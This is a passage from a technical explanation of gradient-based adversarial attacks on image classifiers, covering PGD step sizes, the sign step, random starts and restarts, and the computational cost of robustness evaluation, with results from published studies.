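No term in the brackets is negative, so the run can lower the loss by at most ½βε²/K. In the two-input example β is 3, so the FGSM error can be at most 1.5. The error reached that limit, because the linear approximation gave a predicted gain of 1.2 and the loss fell by 0.3. The first four PGD steps cover the same distance with an error of at most 0.375. The total gain predicted from their gradients was 1.4625 and the actual gain was 1.65, so the error was 0.1875.

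This result bounds the prediction errors but doesn't guarantee how high the run will climb. The gradients can shrink along the way, or the run can end at a lower peak. The two-input loss has such a peak at (−1, 1), where the loss is 0.7. Both gradient entries point outwards there, so a run that gets close to this corner gets stuck in it.

Networks with ReLU units satisfy the smoothness assumption only loosely. Mądry and colleagues point out that ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, make the loss not continuously differentiable. The gradient jumps at the border between two linear regions, which no finite β allows. Suppose its entries jump by J in total. A step of size ε/K that crosses the border then has an extra error of up to Jε/K. If the run crosses each border once, the total error still shrinks in proportion to 1/K. If it zigzags across the same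 border at every step, the errors can add up to Jε however short the steps are. The argument is therefore only a guide for real networks.

The case for many small steps also assumes that a gradient stays informative for the length of one step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers for which this largely fails. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class partly at random and receives a reward if it is correct. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. The gradients were smaller than in an ordinary network and their direction was very unstable, so PGD made little progress within a practical number of steps. But adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks still fooled the networks trained by reinforcement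 learning, which is a sign of gradient masking.

### Measurements on trained networks

The best-known comparison comes from a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against 7-step PGD. The budget was 8 pixel levels and each PGD step moved 2 levels. Its accuracy under white-box attacks was:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
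| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

FGSM lowered accuracy by 31.2 percentage points, three quarters of the 41.5 points that 20 steps achieved. The first gradient evaluation has by far the largest effect. Going from FGSM to 7 steps lowers accuracy by about one more point per extra evaluation, and going from 7 to 20 lowers it by about a third of a point per evaluation. Still, testing this network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten points. The PGD runs started at random points, so the gap between FGSM and PGD isn't purely an effect of the number of steps, but the two PGD rows differ only in that number.

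Mądry and colleagues also tracked the loss during individual PGD runs. It rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, at a much lower level on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Some of the perturbations PGD found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation, such a change lowers the loss, so the extra steps had reached perturbations that FGSM would never choose. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, but the perturbations aligned less with the original gradient as the budget grew.

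Measurements after every step show the diminishing returns in more detail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 and a step size tuned for a run of seven steps. Accuracy was 65.5% after the first step and 52.8% after the second, then 46.7%, 44.9%, 43.8%, 43.4% and 43.2%. The share of pixel values at the edge of their allowed range rose from 31.7% to 86.9% over the same seven steps. By the end, most values could move again only if the sign of their gradient changed.

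Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss and gradient along complete PGD runs. Durgule trained three small networks, each with two convolutional layers, on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One was trained normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range. Durgule ran PGD 3,000 times on each model, using only images the model had classified correctly. Each run took 20 steps of ε/4 from a random start.

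At a budget of 0.1, the average loss of all three models rose during the early steps and levelled off before the twentieth. The normally trained model's loss rose steeply, and its failures were concentrated immediately after the first step. One step is often enough against such a model, as early FGSM results on undefended networks also suggest. The robust models kept classifying many images correctly for several steps or for the whole run.

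Durgule used cosine similarity to measure how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the model trained with a budget of 0.1, but only 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2. In the second model, moving a quarter of the budget turned the gradient almost to a right angle, so the starting gradient gives little basis for a single full-size step. The similarity rose later in the run, so the attack eventually moved in a consistent direction.

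A less stable gradient doesn't indicate a stronger model in any simple way. The model with the less stable gradient kept 68.24% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, and the other kept 8.35%. Durgule also argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two models' average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, despite the 60-point gap in accuracy. But those losses come from runs at a budget of 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are expected. Durgule acknowledges that the study covers only one dataset and one small architecture.

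On larger photographs, Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with a budget ε of 4/255 and steps of ε/4. The median number of steps needed was three. Starting from the original image, three steps can change a pixel value by at most 3 of the 4 levels allowed, so the model misclassified at least half of the images before the attack could use its full budget. Most successful attacks on defended models also needed few steps, but some images took thousands.

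### Steps that are too short

A run of K steps of size α can move each input value by at most Kα from where it started. A run from the original input can therefore reach the edge of the ε-ball only if Kα ≥ ε.

Kurakin and colleagues built this condition into the basic iterative method. With steps of one pixel level, they set the number of steps to ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever was smaller. For a budget of 16 levels, this gives 20 steps. They chose the rule by trial so that the attack could reach the edge of the ball without too much computation.

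An attack that violates the condition can be weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this with classifiers for computer security. One of their datasets, UNSW-NB15, contains records of network connections to be classified as normal traffic or attacks. They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and trained a small network with two hidden layers. In an earlier study, they had found that PGD did less damage than FGSM. This surprised the reviewers, so they repeated the test with five step sizes.

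They attacked the network at nine budgets from 0.033 to 0.30 and summarised the results in a robustness index, the average accuracy over the range of budgets from 0 to 0.30. A higher index means a weaker attack. Every PGD run had 10 steps:

| Attack | Farthest a value can move (10α) | Budgets within reach, out of nine | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The full budget | 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.776 |
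| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at the three smallest step sizes and stronger at the two largest, the only ones with a reach long enough for every budget. At α = 0.005 the attack seems to have had almost no effect, judging by the network's reported accuracy of 0.774 without any attack, though that figure may come from a different sample.

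Rajhans and Khawarev make an arithmetic error in their explanation. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget, but they treat these steps as enough to use all of it and conclude that PGD regains its strength at large budgets. They also suggest that clipping stops PGD from reaching the edge at small budgets, but clipping moves any value that passes the edge back onto it. PGD falls short at the large budgets. With α = 0.01 and a start at the original input, ten steps produce the same perturbation at every budget from 0.10 upwards, because no value ever needs clipping.

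For the same reason, the effect is not specific to rescaled tabular data, as they claim. It would also appear with images if 10 steps of half a pixel level had to cover a budget of 8. The index values come from single runs without confidence intervals, but the maximum reach is the step size times the number of steps.

They recommend setting α = ε/K separately for each budget, which gives a reach of exactly ε. That is enough only for values whose gradient never changes sign. In the two-input example, four steps of 0.25 ended at (1, −0.5) with a loss of 1.65, because the first step moved δ₂ in the wrong direction. The run needed two more steps to reach the corner. A reach of 2ε lets any value move from one edge of its range to the other.

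In published settings, the step sizes usually add up to more than the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, the steps in the 7-step attack by Mądry and colleagues total 14 levels, and those in their 20-step attack total 40. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, for a budget of 0.3. In the runs that Durgule recorded, the total was five times the budget.

### Steps that are too long

Long steps bring back the problem that PGD is meant to solve. With α = 1 in the two-input example, the first step goes to (1, 1), as FGSM does. The gradient there is (−0.5, −1.3), so the second step returns to (0, 0) and the third goes to (1, 1) again. The run keeps alternating between losses of 0 and −0.3. With α = 0.75 it alternates between (0, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), and its loss never exceeds 0.06. With α = 0.5 it reaches the best corner in four steps, two fewer than with α = 0.25, so a longer step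 speeds up the attack until it is long enough to make the run alternate without reaching that corner.

Doldo and colleagues frequently observed these cycles on real networks, in runs that failed to fool the model. With a fixed step size, each PGD step depends only on the current point, so if the attack returns to an earlier point, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same moves. Doldo and colleagues explain the typical case with a loss peak that lies outside the ball. The attack steps towards the peak, clipping moves the point back to the edge, and the next step overshoots in the other direction along that edge.

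In a run against a robust CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between successive sign patterns settled at about 0.7, while patterns two steps apart were identical. If every entry is +1 or −1, a similarity of 0.7 means that about 15% of the signs changed at each step. The other 85% of the values must have been at the edge of their range, since a value that moves the same way at every step would otherwise keep moving. Most of the perturbation had therefore stopped changing, and the rest was switching back and forth.

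In theory, a run can also circle a peak inside the ball, and shorter steps would let it settle there. Doldo and colleagues saw no such case, probably because nearly all the volume of a box with thousands of dimensions is close to its boundary. A run that enters a cycle will never succeed, but a run with another step size still may, as in the two-input example.

Theory offers no fixed step size that always works. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that a sign step is equivalent to an ordinary gradient step whose length depends on the current gradient, and that setting the length this way can prevent convergence even for convex problems, the easiest class in optimisation. Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size by hand. It starts with steps of 2ε and shortens them during the run, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor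 Purification* (2026).

### Whether the sign is needed

The argument for the sign step assumes a linear loss, but PGD takes many steps because the loss isn't linear. A more practical reason for keeping the sign, given by Mądry and colleagues, is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Critics quoted in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, object that the sign discards the sizes of the gradient's entries.

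 *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) also lists several attacks that replace the sign step with a rescaled or raw gradient.

The two-input example supports the objection. The gradient at the start is (1, 0.2). A single step along the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest entry uses the full budget, goes to (1, 0.2), where the loss is 0.74. FGSM, with the same gradient, ended at a loss of −0.3. The raw step moved δ₂ only a little because the gradient entry for δ₂ was small. Small entries also change sign most easily, so moving the corresponding inputs by the full budget is risky.

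On real networks, the raw gradient works less well than this suggests. Yang and colleagues compared three attacks on the robust CIFAR-10 network described above:

| Attack | Accuracy after 7 steps | Values at the edge of their range |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the sign | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with the raw gradient | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient descent (RGD) | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Removing the sign from PGD made the attack weaker. Values with small gradient entries hardly moved, and many were still at their starting point after seven steps. Yang and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, which shows that the upper limit on a step's gain grows with the size of the change. A larger change may therefore achieve more, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

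The paper that introduces RGD also faults PGD's clipping. Once PGD has clipped a value to the edge of the budget, later steps don't account for how strongly earlier gradients pushed it outwards, so a weak gradient in the other direction can pull it back in. RGD adds up the raw gradients in a hidden variable that may go beyond the budget, and gives the model a clipped copy. A value then leaves the edge only after the opposing gradients have outweighed the earlier ones. RGD needs the same number of gradient evaluations as PGD.

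Across 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget, RGD's average robust accuracy after seven steps was never higher than sign-based PGD's. RGD's advantage was usually less than half a percentage point, and at most 1.15 points. PGD with the raw gradient did worse than the sign version in 15 of the 19 combinations, by almost five points in the worst case.

Much of the sign's appeal is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for every attack, searching seven values between 0.2ε and 2ε for the sign version. For the raw versions they had to search from 1 to 30,000 or more, because input gradients are tiny and their size varies from model to model. Doldo and colleagues add that attacks without the sign have often performed about as well as PGD once they run for enough steps. The sign is therefore more a convenience than a necessity. It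 gives a usable step size from the budget alone and does little to weaken the attack.

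## What random starts and restarts add

PGD usually starts at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball instead of at the original input, where the gradient may be misleading. Even a one-step attack can benefit from a random start. Many evaluations also repeat the whole attack from several random points and keep the most damaging result for each input. These restarts give the attack more chances to reach a high loss, but they help only if runs from different points end differently.

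### A random step before FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues measured what a random start adds to an attack with a single gradient step. Their attack, R+FGSM, moves a short distance at random before it computes the gradient, to get away from the sharp curvature that one-step training can create around an image. In the version they tested on ImageNet, each part uses half of the perturbation budget:

x′ = x + ½ε · r

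x_adv = x′ + ½ε · sign(g′)

Here r contains a random +1 or −1 for every input value, and g′ is the gradient of the loss at x′. No value can move by more than ε in total, and the attack still needs only one gradient evaluation.

The two-input loss used earlier, L = δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 1.5δ₁δ₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, illustrates the effect. FGSM goes to (1, 1), where the loss is −0.3. R+FGSM has four equally likely starting points:

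| Point after the random step | Gradient there | Final point | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.55) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1.75, −0.55) | (1, −1) | 2.3 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.95) | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (1.75, 0.95) | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

All four results are better than FGSM's, and their average is 0.875. When the random step raises δ₁ to 0.5, the gradient entry for δ₂ is already negative, so the attack moves δ₂ in the right direction.

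If the loss were linear, the random step would use up part of the perturbation budget without raising the loss on average, so the expected gain of R+FGSM would be ½ε‖g‖₁, half of FGSM's. If R+FGSM does better than FGSM on a real network, the gradient at the original input must be a poor guide to the loss farther away.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues combined the random step with the least-likely-class attack. With a budget of 16/256 and 10,000 images, the error rates were:

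| Network | Training | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3 | On one-step examples | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | On one-step examples | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

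The random step made the attack stronger on all five networks, including the undefended ones, and required no extra gradient evaluation. A second gradient evaluation usually helped more, except on the Inception v3 network trained on one-step examples, where a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient at the original image.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also describes Inception v3 networks trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. Two gradient steps again beat the random step followed by one gradient step against these networks, which suggests that their gradients were more informative.

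*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation for the effect of random steps during training. A random step makes the final perturbation smaller on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. In R+FGSM, a value ends at the edge of its range if its random sign matches the sign of its gradient entry, and otherwise returns to where it began. If the two signs are unrelated, about half of the values are unchanged, and the perturbation's Euclidean length is 29% below FGSM's.

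For the specially trained Inception v3, however, most of the rise in error from 26.6% to 64.8% must come from computing the gradient at a different point, not from the smaller perturbation. That network's accuracy had barely changed when Kurakin and colleagues varied the one-step budget from 2 to 16 pixel levels.

The random step doesn't always help. Tramèr and colleagues also compared FGSM with R+FGSM on ten MNIST networks, half of them trained on FGSM examples. R+FGSM caused a higher error rate on seven networks, the same rate on one and a slightly lower rate on two. The largest increase, from 4.3% to 40.6%, was on a network trained on FGSM examples. When the same architecture was trained on FGSM examples with input dropout, which randomly removes some input values during training, its error rate was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R+FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues think dropout had made the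 training examples more varied.

### Where a run ends depends on where it starts

PGD needs a random start less than FGSM does, because it computes most of its gradients away from the original input. But the starting point can determine which peak of the loss PGD reaches. The two-input loss, for example, has a global maximum of 2.3 at (1, −1) and a local maximum of 0.7 at (−1, 1).

With very small sign steps, it is possible to work out where every run will end. The gradient is (1 − 1.5δ₂, 0.2 − 1.5δ₁), so δ₁ rises as long as δ₂ is below 0.667, and δ₂ rises as long as δ₁ is below 0.133. Suppose a run starts with both inputs below these values. Both rise at the same speed, and the outcome depends on which one reaches its turning point first:

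- If δ₁ reaches 0.133 first, δ₂ begins to fall and the run ends at (1, −1), with a loss of 2.3.
- If δ₂ reaches 0.667 first, δ₁ begins to fall and the run ends at (−1, 1), with a loss of 0.7.

The same reasoning works when both inputs start above their turning points and fall towards them. When one starts above and the other below, the run is already heading for one of the two corners. In every case, the run ends at the weaker peak if the starting value of δ₂ − δ₁ is greater than 0.667 − 0.133, or 0.533. These starting points form a right-angled triangle with two short sides of 1.467 and an area of 1.076. The whole square has an area of 4, so about 27% of uniformly random starts lead to the weaker peak.

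Three independent runs all end there with probability 0.27³, or 1.9%. An attacker who keeps the best of three therefore finds the maximum 98.1% of the time, compared with 73% for a single random start. But a run from the original input, (0, 0), finds it every time, so a single random start can do worse than no random start.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. Its first run starts at the original input, and later runs start at random points nearby. Once a run has succeeded, the next one starts half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example so far, or at half the budget if that is closer. According to Croce and Hein, restarts help most attacks because they explore more of the input space, especially on models trained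 for robustness.

### The chance that every run fails

Let p be the probability that one run from a random start fools the model on a particular input. If the model is deterministic and the starts are independent, the probability that all R runs fail is

(1 − p)^R

Some published tables, including those by Mądry and colleagues, count the first run as a restart, so "20 restarts" means 20 runs. With 20 runs, an input with p = 0.5 almost never survives, while one with p = 0.1 survives 12% of the time and one with p = 0.01 survives 82%. A 95% chance of success takes 29 runs at p = 0.1, about 300 at p = 0.01 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001.

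An input counts as robust only if no run fools the model on it. Suppose two runs each fool a model on 50 of 100 images, and 45 of those images are the same in both runs. Together the runs fool the model on 55 images, so the measured robust accuracy is 45%. Averaging the accuracies from the two runs would give 50%, the same as either run alone.

The value of p differs from input to input, so the expected robust accuracy after R runs is the average of (1 − p)^R over all inputs. Suppose there are 100 images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. For 50 of them every run succeeds, for 10 a run succeeds with probability 0.1, for 5 with probability 0.001, and for the remaining 35 no run can succeed. The expected results are:

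| Runs per image | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% |
| 10 | 43.4% |
| 50 | 39.8% |
| 100 | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 35.0% |

The first run succeeds on the easy images, and the images left for later runs are increasingly difficult. Using the average p of 0.51 for every image would therefore badly underestimate robust accuracy, predicting less than 0.1% after ten runs.

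The table also shows that a plateau can be misleading. Doubling the number of runs from 50 to 100 lowers the accuracy by only 0.3 points, so an evaluator might well stop there. The measured accuracy would still be 4.5 points too high, because 100 runs are usually too few for the attack to succeed on most of the five images with p = 0.001.

### How much the peaks differ

Restarts would be almost useless if every peak had nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this on ordinary and adversarially trained networks by running PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the loss levelled off. They published histograms for five images from each dataset. For both kinds of network, the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, without outliers.

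The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the runs ended about as unrelated as they had begun. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the ball.

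For the images they studied, the clustering of losses strongly supports their view that PGD comes close to the best a gradient attack can do. If even one start in 33,000 led to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs would have had about a 95% chance of finding it. The small number of images is a greater weakness, because even if the losses failed to cluster for 45% of all images, a random sample of five would include none of them about 5% of the time.

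### Why restarts still helped on MNIST

Restarts nevertheless lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. The budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, and each PGD step moved 0.01:

| White-box attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
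| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

This fits with the tight clusters, because accuracy depends only on whether the loss gets high enough to change the model's answer. Suppose the runs on some image all end with losses between 0.60 and 0.70, and the answer changes at 0.69. Only the runs with the highest losses produce an adversarial example. If one run in ten gets that far, a single run will probably fail, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of at least one success.

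The effect is also small. With 40 steps, going from one run to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, so the extra runs made no difference for about 97% of the images. With 100 steps, they lowered it by 2.5 points. FGSM alone would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points.

At first, lengthening the run lowered accuracy more per gradient evaluation than adding restarts did. Going from 40 to 100 steps took 60 more evaluations and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, whereas 19 extra runs of 40 steps took 760 evaluations and lowered it by 2.8 points. But the 100-step run still failed on some images for which at least one of the shorter runs succeeded. Among the attacks in the table that used at most 800 evaluations, 20 runs of 40 steps gave the best result.

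### Where the losses do not cluster

Some defences make the starting point far more important. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits (class scores) to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that take less computation and need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing (CLP) trains the network to give similar logits to pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits.

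Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own CLP and LSQ networks, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. They first searched for a good combination of step size and number of steps, then added restarts. On 1,000 MNIST images, with a budget of 76.5 pixel levels (0.3 of the range), the accuracies were:

| Network | No attack | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
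|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, trained on unmodified images | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Gradient evaluations per image | 0 | 40 | 200 | 2,000,000 |

Better settings for a single run revealed about half of the false robustness of CLP and LSQ, and restarts revealed most of the rest. Only the number of runs changes between the fourth and fifth columns, and the added restarts lowered accuracy by 25 points for CLP and 34 for LSQ, but by less than 5 for the adversarially trained network.

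Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for individual images on the CLP network. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached a loss of 2.30, which guarantees a wrong answer, and the rest stopped at much lower peaks. Mądry and colleagues had found that final losses cluster tightly, so this clustering depends on the network and isn't general to gradient attacks. Plots of the loss around the images also show many local maxima close together.

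A single run of SPSA, which estimates the gradient from differences in the loss at randomly chosen points, was much weaker than PGD with many restarts. It left the CLP network with 44.8% accuracy and the LSQ network with 54.1%. Both figures are lower than under the 40-step PGD attack, which is a sign of gradient masking, but about 40 to 50 points higher than after 10,000 runs of PGD.

Restarts can change which of two defences looks better. Mosbach and colleagues combined adversarial logit pairing with full adversarial training on MNIST. After a single run of 200 steps, the combined defence had 93.8% accuracy and adversarial training alone had 92.7%. After 10,000 runs, the figures were 85.7% and 88.0%. With only 1,000 test images, gaps of one or two points are uncertain, but the ranking from a single run was clearly unreliable.

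On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 16 levels, changing the number and size of steps lowered accuracy more than restarts did. The LSQ network's accuracy was 27.0% under 10 steps of 2 levels and 7.0% under 400 steps of 4 levels, then 1.7% when Mosbach and colleagues repeated the longer attack 100 times. Under the same three attacks, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 16.0%, 7.6% and 6.7%. An evaluator who used all the available compute to restart the 10-step attack might have missed most of this drop.

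Kannan and colleagues had also released a network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The same three attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, lowered its accuracy from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing may add some real robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network, trained with logit squeezing and strong random noise added to the images, levels off after nine random restarts. It also reports that an attack with an unlimited budget reduces accuracy to zero, as it should if the gradients are useful. These checks rule out the simplest forms of gradient masking. But accuracy can level off by nine runs even when some remaining inputs could be defeated from a small fraction of starts. If each run succeeds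 on an input with probability p = 0.01, all nine would fail 91% of the time.

### Ways to make the runs more different

Restarts work best when the runs explore different possibilities, and uniformly random pixel changes are a weak way to make them do so. A random start changes every pixel, but in a nearly linear model most of the effects on the output cancel. Two starting points can therefore be far apart in pixel values but produce almost the same outputs.

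Output-diversified starts, which Tashiro and colleagues proposed in 2020, spread the starting points in the model's outputs rather than its inputs. The attack gives each class score a random weight, takes a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum, and then runs ordinary PGD from there. Each run draws new weights, so the highest-scoring wrong class at the start may differ between runs. Finding the start takes a few extra gradient evaluations per run.

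Another approach, the multi-targeted attack, runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn and keeps any success. Ordinary runs tend to push towards whichever wrong class is already most likely, so many restarts may aim for the same class even if another would be easier to reach within the box.

Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, credit this attack to Qin and colleagues and call it the best white-box attack reported at the time against the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues. The number of runs it needs grows with the number of classes. One pass takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and random restarts multiply these numbers.

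WITCHcraft adds randomness within a single run. At every step, it multiplies each entry of the gradient's sign by a separate random number between 0 and 2α, where α is the average step size. This can break the cycles in which PGD with a fixed step size gets stuck, such as the one in the two-input example with α = 1. If the random factors for the first step are 1.5 and 0.3, the attack moves to (1, 0.3) instead of (1, 1). The gradient at (1, 0.3) is (0.55, −1.3), so δ₁ stays at 1, δ₂ keeps falling, and the run ends at the maximum.

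Chiang and colleagues tested WITCHcraft on the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, the results were:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| WITCHcraft, 20 steps | 20 | 45.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 45.29% |
| WITCHcraft, 100 steps | 100 | 45.20% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs | 200 | 45.21% |

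With 20 steps, WITCHcraft's random step sizes lowered accuracy by 1.12 points without extra computation. With 100 steps, WITCHcraft matched ten restarts of the 20-step attack with half the computation, but plain PGD with 100 steps came within 0.09 points of it, or nine images in 10,000. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning the step size made ordinary PGD stronger on this network, so part of the advantage at 20 steps may be due to a poor fixed step size.

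The benefit was clearer on MNIST. After 100 steps, accuracy was 92.52% under PGD and 91.68% under WITCHcraft. After 500 steps, it was 91.91% and 91.00%, so WITCHcraft lowered accuracy more in 100 steps than PGD did in 500. In a separate test with 40 steps and a range of step sizes, the weakest WITCHcraft result was better than the strongest PGD result. But even 500 steps of WITCHcraft left accuracy above the 90.4% and 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues had reached with 20 runs, though differences in the test set-up could explain some of that gap.

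### Restarts on models that answer at random

The (1 − p)^R calculation assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Some defences add random noise each time they classify an image, so the same image can get different answers. Keeping the worst of R results then counts chance errors as successful attacks.

Suppose such a model gets an unchanged image wrong 5% of the time. If an evaluator classifies the image 20 times and counts any error as a failure, the image fails with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even without an attack. Checking the answer after every step of PGD makes the problem worse, because a test with 20 runs of 40 steps includes 800 checks, and the model can err by chance on any of them.

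Taking a majority vote over many random draws reduces this risk. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier that adds noise to the features inside the network, classifies 100 noisy versions and returns the most common answer. It can decline to answer when the vote is too divided. They estimate a 0.0045 probability that the vote is wrong on an image the classifier is supposed to get right. If every image had that error probability, keeping the worst of ten results for each image would wrongly count 4.4% of the images as failures, and keeping the worst of 100 would wrongly count 36%.

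Their results suggest that chance errors were much rarer than this in practice. When the classifier had to answer every time, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD was 54.61% after one run and 54.57% after ten. A deterministic network they used for comparison stayed at 53.92%. Ten restarts therefore added almost no successes, real or false.

Addepalli and colleagues suggest drawing the 100 noise vectors in advance and using the same set for every image, which makes the model deterministic. If a defence must draw new noise each time, the evaluator can use the restarts only to find the most promising perturbation, then classify the perturbed image many times with fresh noise and report the average error rate. Running the same test on unchanged images gives the model's error rate without an attack.

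## How much computation to spend, and what the result proves

On the CIFAR-10 test set, PGD with 20 steps and 10 runs can take two million gradient evaluations, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. More computation never raises the measured robust accuracy, provided that the evaluator counts every successful attack, but extra steps soon lower it very little. Changing the loss or adding a different kind of attack often lowers it more.

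### Counting the cost

An evaluation rarely needs the full two million gradient computations. One adversarial example is enough to count an image as not robust, so the program can drop that image from all later runs. It can also skip images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Suppose a model classifies 8,500 of the 10,000 images correctly before any attack and 5,000 after one run of PGD. The first run takes at most 8,500 × 20 = 170,000 gradient computations, and the other nine take at most 5,000 × 20 × 9 = 900,000. The total is at most 1.07 million, slightly more than half of the full two million.

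Stopping within a run saves less here. If the 3,500 images that fail in the first run take three steps on average, stopping then saves 3,500 × 17 = 59,500 evaluations. Checking for failure adds almost no computation, because each gradient evaluation begins with a forward pass that already gives the model's prediction at the current point. Most of the computation goes to images that survive, so a robust model takes much longer to evaluate than a weak one. If an undefended network fails on every image within about three steps, PGD needs around 30,000 evaluations, three times as many as FGSM.

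Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that a single PGD run of 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once, since each step needs a backward pass as well as a forward one.

### What more iterations achieve

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, attacked several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Three of them had these accuracies:

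| Training method | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 50.38% | 47.35% | 46.96% | 44.57% |
| TRADES, another multi-step method | 54.43% | 52.39% | 52.16% | 48.75% |
| A single-step method by Wong and colleagues | 49.66% | 46.41% | 46.03% | 43.12% |

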